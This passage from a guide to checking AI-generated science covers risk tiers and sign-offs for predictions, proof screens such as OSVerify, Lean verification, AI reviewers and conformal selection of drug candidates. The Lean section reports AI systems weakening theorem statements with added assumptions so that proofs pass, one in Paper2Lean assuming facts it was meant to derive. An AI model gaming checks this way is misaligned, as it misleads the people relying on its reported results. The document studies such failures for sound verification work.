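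In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA also jointly published ten principles, set out in the EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The principles call for validation and oversight in proportion to model risk, scheduled monitoring, and assessment of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. They set no thresholds, so a laboratory can't use them to work out how much checking is enough. Most uses of AI in medicines fall outside the EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *The EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles* (2026).

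The FDA is considering a similar pair of ratings for medical devices that use generative AI, one for how independently the device acts and one for how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) and supports it, but wants the FDA to refine it.

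The FDA's draft leaves out drug discovery, and its two ratings don't include how many other people will reuse a result. That makes sense for an agency judging evidence about a particular drug, but a laboratory that borrows the framework for other kinds of science needs to also consider how widely a result will be reused.

### Four predictions and who signs for them

For each tier above the lowest, a laboratory should name a step that must not begin until a particular person has signed off. This hold is best placed just before the first step that is expensive or impossible to reverse, since a check can't prevent harm that has already happened. Earlier steps can go ahead during the check, which preserves much of the time the AI saved. The person signing off needs access to the underlying evidence and the authority to refuse.

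The table applies the five questions to four common cases. The assignments are suggestions, and a laboratory with different stakes could defend different ones.

| Prediction | Tier | Who signs | What waits for the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of compounds for a cheap assay | Lowest | The scientist who runs the assay | Nothing, unless a compound is hazardous to handle |
| Protein structure used to plan a four-month experiment | Middle | A structural biologist who neither ran the prediction nor designed the experiment, but may work in the same laboratory | Buying costly materials or using scarce samples |
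| New material for a public database | Middle | A database curator from outside the group that submitted it | Public release of the entry |
| Toxicity prediction that informs a first human dose | Top | A toxicologist from outside the project, followed by an ethics board | The first dose |

The ranking needs the least checking because the assay will soon show which chosen compounds are active. In the earlier example, an expert's reading cost far more than the $50 assays it would have saved. At minimum, the ranking needs an automatic check for duplicate and impossible structures, and a test of whether it only reflects which batch the data came from. In *AI and Machine Learning for Proteomics-Driven Drug Discovery*, a review of AI in large-scale protein studies, Basak (2026) warns that some models memorise batch-specific patterns unless researchers control for them. The scientist should also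 include a few randomly chosen low-ranked compounds in each run to look for false negatives.

This low tier applies only to the decision to run the assay. If someone proposes to skip the assay and test the top compound in animals, the prediction needs a new tier for that decision.

The protein structure is a harder case, because the experiment may not reveal that the structure was wrong. Suppose a team wants to know whether a drug acts by binding to a certain enzyme. It uses the predicted structure to find the likely binding site, alters that site and sees no change in the drug's effect. After four months of work, the team may conclude that the drug doesn't bind to the enzyme, when the team had altered the wrong site.

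At a minimum, the reviewer should check the model's confidence in the region that matters, because the average for the whole protein can be high even when the prediction there is poor. The minimum also includes comparing the prediction with measured structures of related proteins and checking whether it left out a partner molecule that changes the protein's shape. If a two-week pilot can show whether the predicted site is real, the team can also move the prediction into the lowest tier by running the pilot first, since a wrong structure would then waste two weeks instead of four months.

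The new material belongs above the lowest tier, even though a wrong entry would waste only a little of each user's time and a curator can delete it. A public database may have thousands of users, and deleting an entry doesn't remove it from the copies they have already downloaded. A program should check that the composition and geometry are consistent and search for the same material under another name. Someone outside the submitting group should then recompute the material's stability by a second method. If the group submits thousands of entries at once, the second calculation can cover a random sample.

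The entry should also name the model and its version, and state that nobody has yet made the material. Changing its status from "predicted" to "made" is a separate claim, which should wait until an outside specialist has examined the measurements. A later section covers what this examination involves and the disputes over materials announced too early.

### The first human dose

A toxicity prediction used to set a first human dose needs the most rigorous expert checking because the next test of the prediction is giving the drug to a person. In a 2006 trial in London, six healthy volunteers received the antibody TGN1412 at a dose that animal studies had suggested was safe, and all six suffered organ failure. No AI was involved, but the trial showed that a prediction based on apparently sound evidence can be wrong and lead to severe harm.

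US regulations require the sponsor, the company or person responsible for a trial, to submit data on a drug's pharmacology and toxicity before testing it in people. The FDA's *General Considerations for the Use of New Approach Methodologies in Drug Development* (2026), a draft on alternatives to animal testing, explains that those data can come from computer models as well as laboratory tests. Models can help choose the first dose, but the FDA considers their results together with everything else known about the drug.

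That other evidence may become thinner. The FDA's draft *Quantitative Systems Pharmacology (QSP)-Based Dose Selection for Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level* (June 2026) covers using a computer model of a drug's action to find the lowest dose likely to have a biological effect. An FDA fact sheet presents the draft as part of a continuing move away from choosing first doses by animal toxicology. Human-based methods may well predict human reactions better than animal studies do, but when a company drops an animal study without replacing it, its decision depends more on the remaining model, which therefore needs stricter testing.

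Choosing a very low dose doesn't remove the need for a good prediction. Cautious dosing after TGN1412 made trials safer, according to HESI's *FIH dose selection beyond MABEL*, a commentary from a scientific working group. But very low starting doses can prolong the stage in which doctors raise the dose step by step, and can give patients too little of the drug to help them. Injuring a patient is a worse error than giving too little of the drug, but patients in an early cancer trial may not have time for a long series of ineffective doses.

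At a minimum, the company should test the model on drugs that were not used to develop it and whose effects in people are known, including some that resemble the new drug. A second team should recalculate the dose from the original data. The company should also compare the prediction with at least one relevant laboratory measurement from outside the model's training data, as an independent check. Trial staff can limit the harm from any remaining error by dosing one volunteer and waiting before dosing the next. In the TGN1412 trial, staff dosed the volunteers minutes apart.

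Existing rules provide part of the sign-off. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* require a trial's sponsor to commit in its application not to begin until the application is in effect and an ethics board has taken responsibility for reviewing and approving each study. The sponsor must also name the person who will monitor the trial. These people may lack the expertise to judge an AI model, so the company should add a toxicologist who didn't build the model, doesn't report to the project's leader and can stop the first dose. The toxicologist will need help from someone who understands the model, since few people can judge both its code and its biology.

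With this much other evidence, the FDA's matrix might rate the AI model as only medium risk, as it did for Drug B. Keeping the prediction in the top tier is stricter, but the extra checks cost little compared with a clinical trial. They also protect volunteers if the company has overestimated how well its other evidence would correct the model's errors.

### When a prediction is in the wrong tier

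One objection to tiers is that people will assign them wrongly. Ratings are more likely to be too low than too high, because a team in a hurry benefits from a low rating. These errors are also hard to notice, since hardly anyone examines the predictions in the lowest tier. The FDA encourages companies to discuss their risk ratings with the agency before they carry out their test plans. A laboratory can similarly ask someone outside the project to confirm each rating.

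Some mistakes will still get through, so the lowest tier needs random audits. The auditor should check whether each sampled prediction is right and find out what people did with it. A correct prediction can be in the wrong tier, for instance if someone has used it to choose a dose for an animal study. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 predictions in the lowest tier belong in the top one. A random audit of 100 predictions would find two of them on average, which is enough to show the sorting rule has a problem, though the other 98 would remain undiscovered. The later section on audits explains how to choose the sample size.

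Predictions also need a way to move to a higher tier, because their uses change. Anyone who relies on a prediction should be able to raise its tier without permission, but lowering it should require the agreement of someone outside the project. A prediction should be reassessed whenever a later test is cancelled, other evidence turns out to be unreliable or the developer updates the model. In its draft, the FDA similarly wants companies that use AI in drug manufacturing to monitor the AI's performance and decide in advance what would trigger a new test. A prediction that moves up should pass the checks of its new tier before anyone takes the next step.

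Putting every prediction in the top tier can make the dangerous ones less safe, because they then get less of the reviewer's time. A reviewer with 20 hours a week can spend four hours on each of five dangerous predictions. If 50 trivial predictions are added and all receive equal time, each gets about 22 minutes.

### Small errors in widely used data

A system built around the worst single outcome will also miss errors that do a little harm many times. If one researcher loses a day to a wrong database entry, hardly anyone would demand an expert check. If 400 researchers each lose a day, the total is nearly two years of one person's work. A curator who spends a day checking the entry before release does the check once for all of them. Reuse therefore has to count when deciding how much checking an entry needs, even when no individual user has much to lose.

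Errors also accumulate when a single project draws on many database entries. A few wrong entries may hardly change an average, but they matter far more to a researcher looking for the best material, because errors that exaggerate a property push entries to the top of the list. Suppose a database of 100,000 materials has 1,000 wrong entries, and 100 materials truly have an exceptional property. If 50 of the wrong entries also appear to have it, a third of the 150 materials on the researcher's shortlist don't have it.

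When AI developers train new models on the same data, those models can repeat the wrong entries and seem to confirm them.

Curators often can't know in advance which data people will reuse. Checking every public entry as though thousands of people would depend on it would waste a lot of expert time, since many entries attract no users. Curators can set the first tier by expected use, then raise it when downloads pass a set number or a developer announces a model trained on the data. By then some users will already have copied the errors, so curators also need dated versions of the database and a way to notify the people who downloaded each version.

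## Screening by machine before an expert reads

When few predictions are valid, an expert who reads all of them spends most of their time on wrong ones. An automated screen can remove many of the wrong predictions first, but it will also reject some valid ones, which nobody will normally look at again. A prediction that passes the screen still needs the minimum checks for its tier.

### How much reading a screen saves

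The formula from Nie and colleagues, applied earlier to compounds, gives the number of candidates an expert must read for each valid one kept:

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) / (*p*(1 − FNR)).

As before, *p* is the base rate. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid candidates that the screen rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of valid candidates that it rejects.

Suppose an AI system writes 2,000 proofs and 5% of them, or 100, are valid. Without a screen, the expert reads 20 proofs for each valid one. A screen with a 5% false negative rate keeps 95 of the valid proofs. If it also removes 60% of the 1,900 invalid proofs, 760 of those remain, so the expert reads 855 proofs to find 95 valid ones, or 9 for each. If it removes 90% of the invalid proofs, the expert reads 3 for each valid one.

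A low figure doesn't always mean a good screen. A screen that passed only the ten most obviously valid proofs out of 100 would score a perfect 1 but lose the other 90. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the false negative rate first.

The simplest screen is to ask an AI model several times whether a proof is right and reject the proof if enough of these votes are no. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes soon stop helping. With a cap of 5% on the share of valid proofs rejected, going from 16 votes to 64 left the share of invalid proofs rejected at about 36% on research problems and didn't raise it on competition problems either. More votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model says no, but they don't make its judgments more accurate. Rejecting a proof after a single no exceeded the cap on both sets of problems.

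### How OSVerify works

Nie and colleagues' own method, OSVerify, uses separate calls to an AI model to look for errors in a proof and to judge each alleged error. It relies on judging being easier, since that means examining one point, while finding an error in a long proof means searching all of it.

The model splits the proof into two consecutive parts, then splits each part again. Two rounds produce up to seven overlapping pieces: the whole proof, its two parts and their four subparts. The model stops earlier if a piece is too small to split usefully.

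The model then looks for possible errors in each piece. It still has the problem and the complete proof, because a step that looks unjustified by itself may rest on something proved earlier. For each suspected error, it must identify the claim or step and explain why the proof might fail there. This stage is meant to miss as few errors as possible, so it produces many false alarms.

A validator, which can be the same model with different instructions, judges each suspected error separately as unreal, minor or substantial (serious enough to invalidate the proof). It repeats the judgment 16 times, and the error's score is the share of "substantial" verdicts. The proof gets the score of its highest-scoring error, because one substantial error is enough to invalidate it.

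The last step is to choose the score at which the screen rejects a proof. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues set this threshold using 100 competition solutions known to be valid, aiming for 90% confidence that the screen would reject no more than 5% of valid solutions. A threshold that rejected five of the 100 wouldn't provide that confidence, because the true rejection rate could still be above 5%, so they allowed only one rejection. On new problems from the same competition, the screen then rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. Voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected none of the invalid ones.

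By the same calculation, a team needs at least 45 solutions known to be valid, and with only 45, the threshold must reject none of them. Where valid results are rare, collecting that many may be the hardest part of setting up a screen.

### Competition problems and research problems

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three sets of solutions. Putnam100 has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university competition. Hard2Verify has 200 AI-written solutions to competition-level problems. FirstProof-Eval has 94 attempts at the 20 research problems of First Proof, a challenge written by leading mathematicians. At least a couple of those problems had been open for years before their authors solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

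They used weak models to imitate research problems that are too hard for the best models. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected at a 5% cap, using the model gpt-oss-120b. The figures in brackets are the number of solutions an expert would read for each valid one kept, calculated with the formula for a pile in which 5% of solutions are valid.

| Solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with a trained validator |
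|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 38% (13.3) | 70% (6.9) | 90% (3.1) |
| Hard2Verify | 69% (7.2) | 85% (4.1) | 83% (4.4) |
| FirstProof-Eval | 36% (13.8) | 58% (9.4) | 62% (8.5) |

Averaged over the three sets, OSVerify left the expert 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did. Training the validator on 1,687 examples of suspected errors raised the reduction to 57%. On the research problems, the reduction was only 34% without this training and 41% with it.

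The research figures are safer for planning than the Putnam100 figures. In Putnam100, every valid solution is an official one and every invalid solution is AI-written, so a screen could raise its score by responding to style. The whole table also somewhat overstates performance, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they were testing.

A laboratory can use test results to decide how strictly to cap the share of valid proofs its verifier rejects. On FirstProof-Eval, loosening the cap from 5% to 10% raised the share of invalid proofs that OSVerify rejected from 58% to about 61%. For 2,000 proofs, 100 of them valid, the looser cap would save the expert from reading about 53 invalid proofs but lose five more valid ones. It is worthwhile only if losing a valid proof matters less than the time it takes to read about 11 invalid ones, which is unlikely for a research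 result.

### Real errors in papers with correct results

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, this time with much stronger models, on 11 OpenAI preprints that each claimed to solve a central problem. It found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own models had missed, and human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real. Because the tool's developers ran the test themselves, and on only 11 papers, it can't establish a detection rate, but it shows that the tool can find errors that matter to specialists.

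The main conclusions of all 11 papers remained valid after revision, so a journal that discarded every paper with a confirmed error would have lost 11 correct results. When a screen finds an error, returning the paper to its authors with the error marked is better than discarding it. They may be able to fix it in an hour, and if they can't, the expert at least avoids a long search for it.

### What a proof checker settles

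In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can replace the AI model's opinion with a much stronger test. Until recently this was rarely practical. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, while Anthropic's AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers.

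*ProofVMM* (2026) summarises four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends for a Lean proof. The formal statement should match a trusted version of the theorem, the code should compile cleanly, the program should have proved exactly that statement, and an independent checker should accept the proof too.

Machines can do most of the work in the last three tests. These tests are necessary because a project can compile while its central theorem depends on "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, as *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out. The independent checker protects against faults in Lean itself. Xena notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through.

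The first test needs a person who understands the theorem. In an example from Xena, someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, although it won't compile any proof of it.

If an error makes a theorem false, the proof will probably fail and expose the error. Errors that weaken the theorem are more dangerous because they make the proof easier. For example, an AI system that can't prove a theorem might add an assumption that covers most of what is hard to prove, and Lean will accept the result.

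In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used their system to turn 20 optimisation papers into Lean projects, all of which compiled with no placeholders. Four experts then compared the 494 formal statements with the papers and found 21 that didn't faithfully express the original. An AI checker had already compared each statement with the source, but the system could still add assumptions later if a proof kept failing. In one case it had assumed key facts it was supposed to derive.

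An error rate of about 4% is low, but the errors were concentrated in seven papers. In the worst of them, a quarter of the statements were unfaithful. Spot-checking one or two papers could easily miss these errors.

Reading the statement is usually much quicker than reading the proof, but not always. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Around 5,600 lines of code define the terms in its statement, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is the successful proof, since omitting a group from the list would normally make the theorem false.

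One good safeguard is to have people approve the statement before anyone writes the proof. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a catalogue of mathematical problems that works this way. Two reviewers other than the author approve each Lean statement, and a digital fingerprint reveals any later change. Palomar, a public registry of Lean proofs, has an AI model judge whether the formal statement is fair, but its policy says this isn't expert review.

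A proof checker also accepts trivial theorems as readily as important ones, so mathematicians still have to judge which proofs are worth their time.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 shows how these checks work on many manuscripts at once. Its 722 manuscripts address 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company gave its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. A specialist could easily need longer than that to read one of the papers.

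About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. By 10 October, 14 other manuscripts had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues describe such repairs as normal for research mathematics.

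None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Formalising the faulty argument would probably have exposed the error, because the step with the wrong sign would have failed. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that manuscripts with code are more reliable, because a single mistake led to all three and more than half of the collection had no code. A better reason to trust a complete formal proof is that a machine has checked every step.

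A mathematician with limited time could use the code to decide what to read. If a manuscript has a complete formal proof, the first thing to read is the formal statement. If it doesn't, someone has to read whatever part of the argument the code doesn't cover. For example, one of the roughly 38 manuscripts whose code leaves out the main theorem announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but Xena found that its code proves only a corollary.

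It also makes sense to start with the manuscripts that others depend on. A single check of the argument with the sign error would have protected three papers.

A laboratory shouldn't treat missing Lean code as a sign of error. A screen that rejected every manuscript without it would have discarded more than half of the collection, including many papers that are probably correct.

### How scientists rated AI reviewers

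Proof checkers can't verify most scientific claims, so an automated screen has to rely on AI models that review papers. Comparing these models' verdicts with human reviewers' is a poor test because human verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

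Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore asked experts to judge individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They assessed whether each criticism was correct, was significant and came with enough evidence.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of all three, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the top-rated human. All three models now have successors. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the issues the AI reviewers raised did not appear in any human review.

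The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine. A human who makes four good points and six minor ones scores 40%, while an AI reviewer that makes three good points and two minor ones scores 60%, even though the human made more good points.

The study also can't provide the error rates for the review-load formula. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study doesn't show how often an AI reviewer would catch a paper that deserved rejection or wrongly reject one.

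Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers, three of which accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms. The AI reviewers often lacked knowledge of the methods accepted in a particular subfield, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and treated minor issues as serious. An automatic screen that treated minor issues as serious would reject valid work. Giving the expert the AI's criticisms as points to examine is safer than letting the AI's verdict decide which papers the expert sees. This kind of review also doesn't establish that the numbers in a paper match the underlying data. A later section on AI-written reports covers that problem.

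### When the generator and the checker miss the same errors

In Kim and colleagues' study, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore usually adds less than a second human would. Overlap is a bigger problem when the system that writes a proof resembles the one that checks it, since both may accept the same false step.

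Suppose a screen rejects 90% of invalid proofs when a laboratory tests it on another system's errors. If the screen cannot detect a fifth of the errors in the laboratory's own proofs and catches 90% of the rest, it will reject only 72% of the invalid ones. If 5% of proofs are valid and the screen wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones, the expert then reads 6.6 proofs for each valid one instead of 3. The invalid proofs that pass will also contain the most convincing errors, so the expert may catch a smaller share of them. The laboratory should therefore test its screen on errors from the system it uses.

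More rounds of similar review may not help. Nie and colleagues describe a number theory paper with a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by two leading AI models had overlooked. OSVerify, which splits up the proof, found it. One success doesn't prove that splitting the proof made the difference, but it suggests that changing the search method can help more than repeating the same kind of review.

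Starting a fresh conversation may also help. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, Wang (2026) used one AI model to attempt a proof and another to criticise the attempts. The first tended to stick with a line of argument during a long conversation, while the critic, which started afresh each time, readily recommended changing direction. A third model often announced flawed solutions, but could find the flaws when asked to look again. Wang also used exact computer arithmetic for the finite calculations, which don't need an AI model's judgment. Even so, the result took about two weeks to find and more than a month to verify.

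Developers can also miss the same errors their model misses. OpenAI initially thought one of its First Proof attempts was likely correct, then reassessed it after outside experts criticized it, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

A screen is much less useful if the AI system can keep trying until an answer passes. Suppose a system can't solve a problem, but each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing the screen. After 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 88%. A laboratory can still use a screen to guide its AI system. Nie and colleagues did this with OSVerify, which helped to solve three open conjectures, and experts then confirmed the proofs. But once a screen has guided the search, a pass from it is no longer strong evidence that the answer is correct. The expert should know how many attempts the system made,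 and a second screen that wasn't used in the search should check the final answer.

### Thresholds that fail on new problems

A threshold that works on one kind of problem can reject too many valid results on another. Nie and colleagues' test with separate calibration solutions used Putnam problems both to set the threshold and to test it, so it doesn't show what would happen if a laboratory set the threshold on competition problems and then screened research papers.

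A valid proof could be rejected just because it is long. OSVerify scores a proof by its worst suspected error, and a longer proof gives the model more places to suspect one. Suppose the validator wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. A valid proof with five false alarms then has about a 5% chance of rejection, which just meets the cap, but a longer one with 30 has a 26% chance. The laboratory wouldn't notice these mistakes because nobody reads the rejected proofs.

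A model may also mistake a standard step for a gap if it has rarely seen the technique, much as the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study misjudged the conventions of unfamiliar subfields. A screen set up using conventional work could therefore wrongly reject the most valuable results most often.

The expert labels used to set the threshold can also be wrong. When Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that experts had labelled valid, they found five invalid. If a screen correctly gives such solutions a high score, its users will think it is rejecting valid work and raise the threshold, which will let similar errors through as well. Before loosening a threshold, someone should recheck the "valid" solutions that the screen would have rejected.

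A team that moves to a new kind of problem should reset the threshold using valid results of that kind. If it has fewer than 45 such results, it can't establish a 5% cap with 90% confidence, and should use the screen only to rank candidates, without discarding any. Experts then start with the candidates that look soundest and read as many as they have time for. Once the screen starts discarding candidates, experts should regularly read a random sample of the rejects, using the methods in the later section on audits.

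## Choosing which candidates to test in the laboratory

The screens in the previous section limit the share of valid results they throw away. A laboratory that pays for every test may care more about the share of its tests that go to candidates that don't work. Chemical suppliers can make more than 70 billion molecules to order, according to *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens*, so a model has to do most of the choosing. The model can rank the molecules, but a ranking alone doesn't show how many of them the laboratory should test.

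If a laboratory tests every candidate that a model predicts to be active with 90% confidence, most of those candidates may still be inactive. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, tried a version of this rule on molecules with known activity against HIV, 3% of which were active. For each molecule, they used the model to produce a set of possible outcomes, adjusted so that the set included the true outcome for 90% of the molecules. They then selected the molecules whose set contained only "active". About 80% of those selected were inactive. When they raised the confidence level to 99%, more than 35% still were.

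The 90% figure was accurate, but only as an average over all the molecules. As in the earlier compound example, the list had more inactive molecules than active ones, even though it included only a small share of all the inactives.

### How conformal selection works

Jin and Candès's method, conformal selection, finds a cutoff by comparing new candidates with compounds with known outcomes. It works with any model that produces scores.

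The laboratory first sets aside some of its tested compounds and trains the model without them. A model tends to give unrealistically low scores to inactive compounds it was trained on, so without this step, new inactive compounds would look promising by comparison.

The model then scores the new candidates and the compounds set aside. These scores give each candidate a p-value, which is small if few known inactives score as high. Choi (2026) describes a simple version in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*. If there are *k* known inactives and *h* of them score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is

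(1 + *h*) / (1 + *k*).

With 99 known inactives, a candidate that outscores them all has a p-value of 1/100, or 0.01. If five of them score at least as high, the p-value is 0.06.

In a library with 9,900 inactive compounds, about 99 would have a p-value of 0.01 or lower by luck, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that a candidate has a 1% chance of being inactive. The last step, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, therefore accounts for the number of candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a threshold, which is the chosen limit multiplied by the candidate's rank and divided by the number of candidates. It then finds the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and selects that candidate and all those before it in the list.

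Suppose a laboratory has ten candidates and wants no more than 20% of its tests to go to inactive ones. The thresholds rise in steps of 0.20 / 10, or 0.02.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | No |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.12 | No |

The other four p-values are above 0.30 and their thresholds go no higher than 0.20, so the laboratory tests four candidates.

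This works because, even if all ten candidates were inactive, on average at most 10 × 0.06 = 0.6 of them would have a p-value of 0.06 or less. That is 15% of the four selected, which is within the limit. Including the fifth candidate would raise the cutoff to 0.12 and allow an average of up to 1.2 inactive candidates among the five, or 24%.

A candidate can be selected for testing even if its p-value is above its own threshold. If the third and fourth p-values were 0.07 and 0.08, the third would be above its threshold of 0.06, but the laboratory would still test all four candidates because the fourth is within its threshold.

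### What the limit promises

The procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected candidates. If the laboratory repeated the process many times, with a fresh set of known compounds and candidates each time, an average of no more than 20% of the selected candidates would turn out to be inactive. This does not guarantee the result for any one candidate or batch. For example, a method would meet the 20% limit if every compound was active in eight batches out of ten and inactive in the other two.

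The average also counts an empty batch as having no errors, which can make the limit look stricter than it is. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) applied conformal selection to lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. They counted roughly the top fifth of molecules as hits and repeated the selection 18 times with a 20% limit. When the known compounds resembled the candidates, the share of selected molecules that weren't hits averaged 16.5%. But a third of the runs selected nothing. The average for the other runs was about 25%, and of all the molecules selected across the runs, 34% weren't hits. These figures are rough because they come from only 18 runs on one dataset, but a laboratory that plans for a fifth of its tests to be wasted should be prepared to lose a third.

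The limit applies to the whole batch, so the last candidates selected are more likely to be inactive than the average candidate. Suppose a batch of 20 contains four inactive compounds, all in the lower-ranked half. Then 40% of that half is inactive. Whether this matters depends on the cost of a test and the value of a hit. If a test costs $5,000 and a hit is worth $20,000, any candidate with more than a 25% chance of being active is worth testing. The lower half has a 60% hit rate, well above that threshold, so this laboratory should choose a looser limit than 20%.

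### When the limit fails

The method can fail when there are too few known inactives. With 99 of them, no p-value can be below 0.01. In the earlier library of 10,000 compounds, the threshold for a 20% limit reaches 0.01 only at rank 500, so the method selects either at least 500 compounds or none. The library has only 100 active compounds, so at least 80% of any batch would be inactive. To keep the average share of inactives within the 20% limit, the method would have to select nothing at least three quarters of the time. With 999 known inactives, the smallest possible batch falls to 50.

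The false discovery rate can also exceed the chosen limit when inactive compounds are more common among the candidates than among the known compounds. The original version of the method divides by the number of all known compounds, active and inactive. That works if inactives are at least as common among the known compounds as among the candidates, but a laboratory's records may contain mostly active compounds. In an example from Choi, 20% of the known compounds are inactive, compared with 80% of the candidates. Dividing by all the known compounds makes the p-values about five times too small, so a 10% limit works like a 50% limit. Since 80% of the candidates are inactive, the false discovery rate can approach 0.50 × 0.80, or 40%. The version used in the example above, which counts only inactives, avoids this problem as long as known inactives and inactive candidates tend to get similar scores.

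Known compounds are often a poor guide to the error rate when the candidates are a new kind of molecule, which is usually what a drug discovery team is looking for. Srivastava and Kassetty tested their selection method on molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds (the ring structures at a molecule's core), comparing them with known compounds whose scaffolds the model had trained on. They set a limit of 20% on the share of selected molecules that were inactive, but the average was 30%. The model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so it gave few of the known inactive compounds high scores. Compared with those compounds, inactive molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds looked more promising than they should have.

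Choi shows that, in the worst case, the false discovery rate can approach 100% even if the share of inactive compounds with unusually high scores is only about one divided by the number of known inactives. In a library of a million compounds, if one in every thousand is an inactive with an unusually high score, there are 1,000 of them, which could fill all the top places in the ranking.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

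The most direct fix is to run a pilot, in which the laboratory tests a random sample of the new library and uses the inactives it finds for comparison. In Choi's example, a pilot of 100 compounds includes 80 inactives, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/81. Adding 199 inactives from older work lowers this to 1/280, which lets the method select smaller batches. But combining the two sets is safe only if old and new inactives get similar scores. Choi also derives a correction for cases where they don't, but the corrected method never selects a candidate that the pilot alone would have left out, so a laboratory that doubts its old data should use only the pilot.

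Pilots can require many measurements. When Srivastava and Kassetty used 428 molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds for comparison, the average false share fell back within the 20% limit, but the method selected an average of only 16 of the 832 candidates. A laboratory wouldn't measure 428 molecules to choose 16, though it might do so to choose several thousand from a much larger library.

A simpler option for a laboratory that can test in small batches is to work down the ranking and stop when too few compounds in a batch are active. This measures the hit rate directly and doesn't require the new compounds to resemble old ones. Conformal selection is most useful when the laboratory has to order all the compounds at once, for instance from a company that synthesises them.

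Several other methods relax the rule that a laboratory must fix its limit before seeing the results. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on the share of false positives in the actual batch. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the bounds for all possible cutoffs hold at once, so a laboratory can look at all of them before deciding how many candidates to test. Most laboratories would want a limit that applies to the actual batch, since that is the batch they have to pay for.

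A laboratory with room for exactly 50 candidates in its next experiment could use the method in Zhu and Simeone's *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026), which estimates the share of false discoveries for a range of batch sizes and then lets the laboratory choose the size. The actual share divided by the estimate is at most 1 on average, so a particular estimate can still be too low.

*ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets experts intervene during the selection. The procedure removes compounds one at a time from the bottom of the ranking and reveals the outcome of each known compound it removes. The experts can use what they learn to retrain the model or reorder the remaining compounds, perhaps to favour a more varied batch. The limit still holds because the experts can't see the outcomes of the known compounds that remain.

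These three methods still assume that the known compounds resemble the new ones, so they don't solve the problem of unfamiliar molecules.

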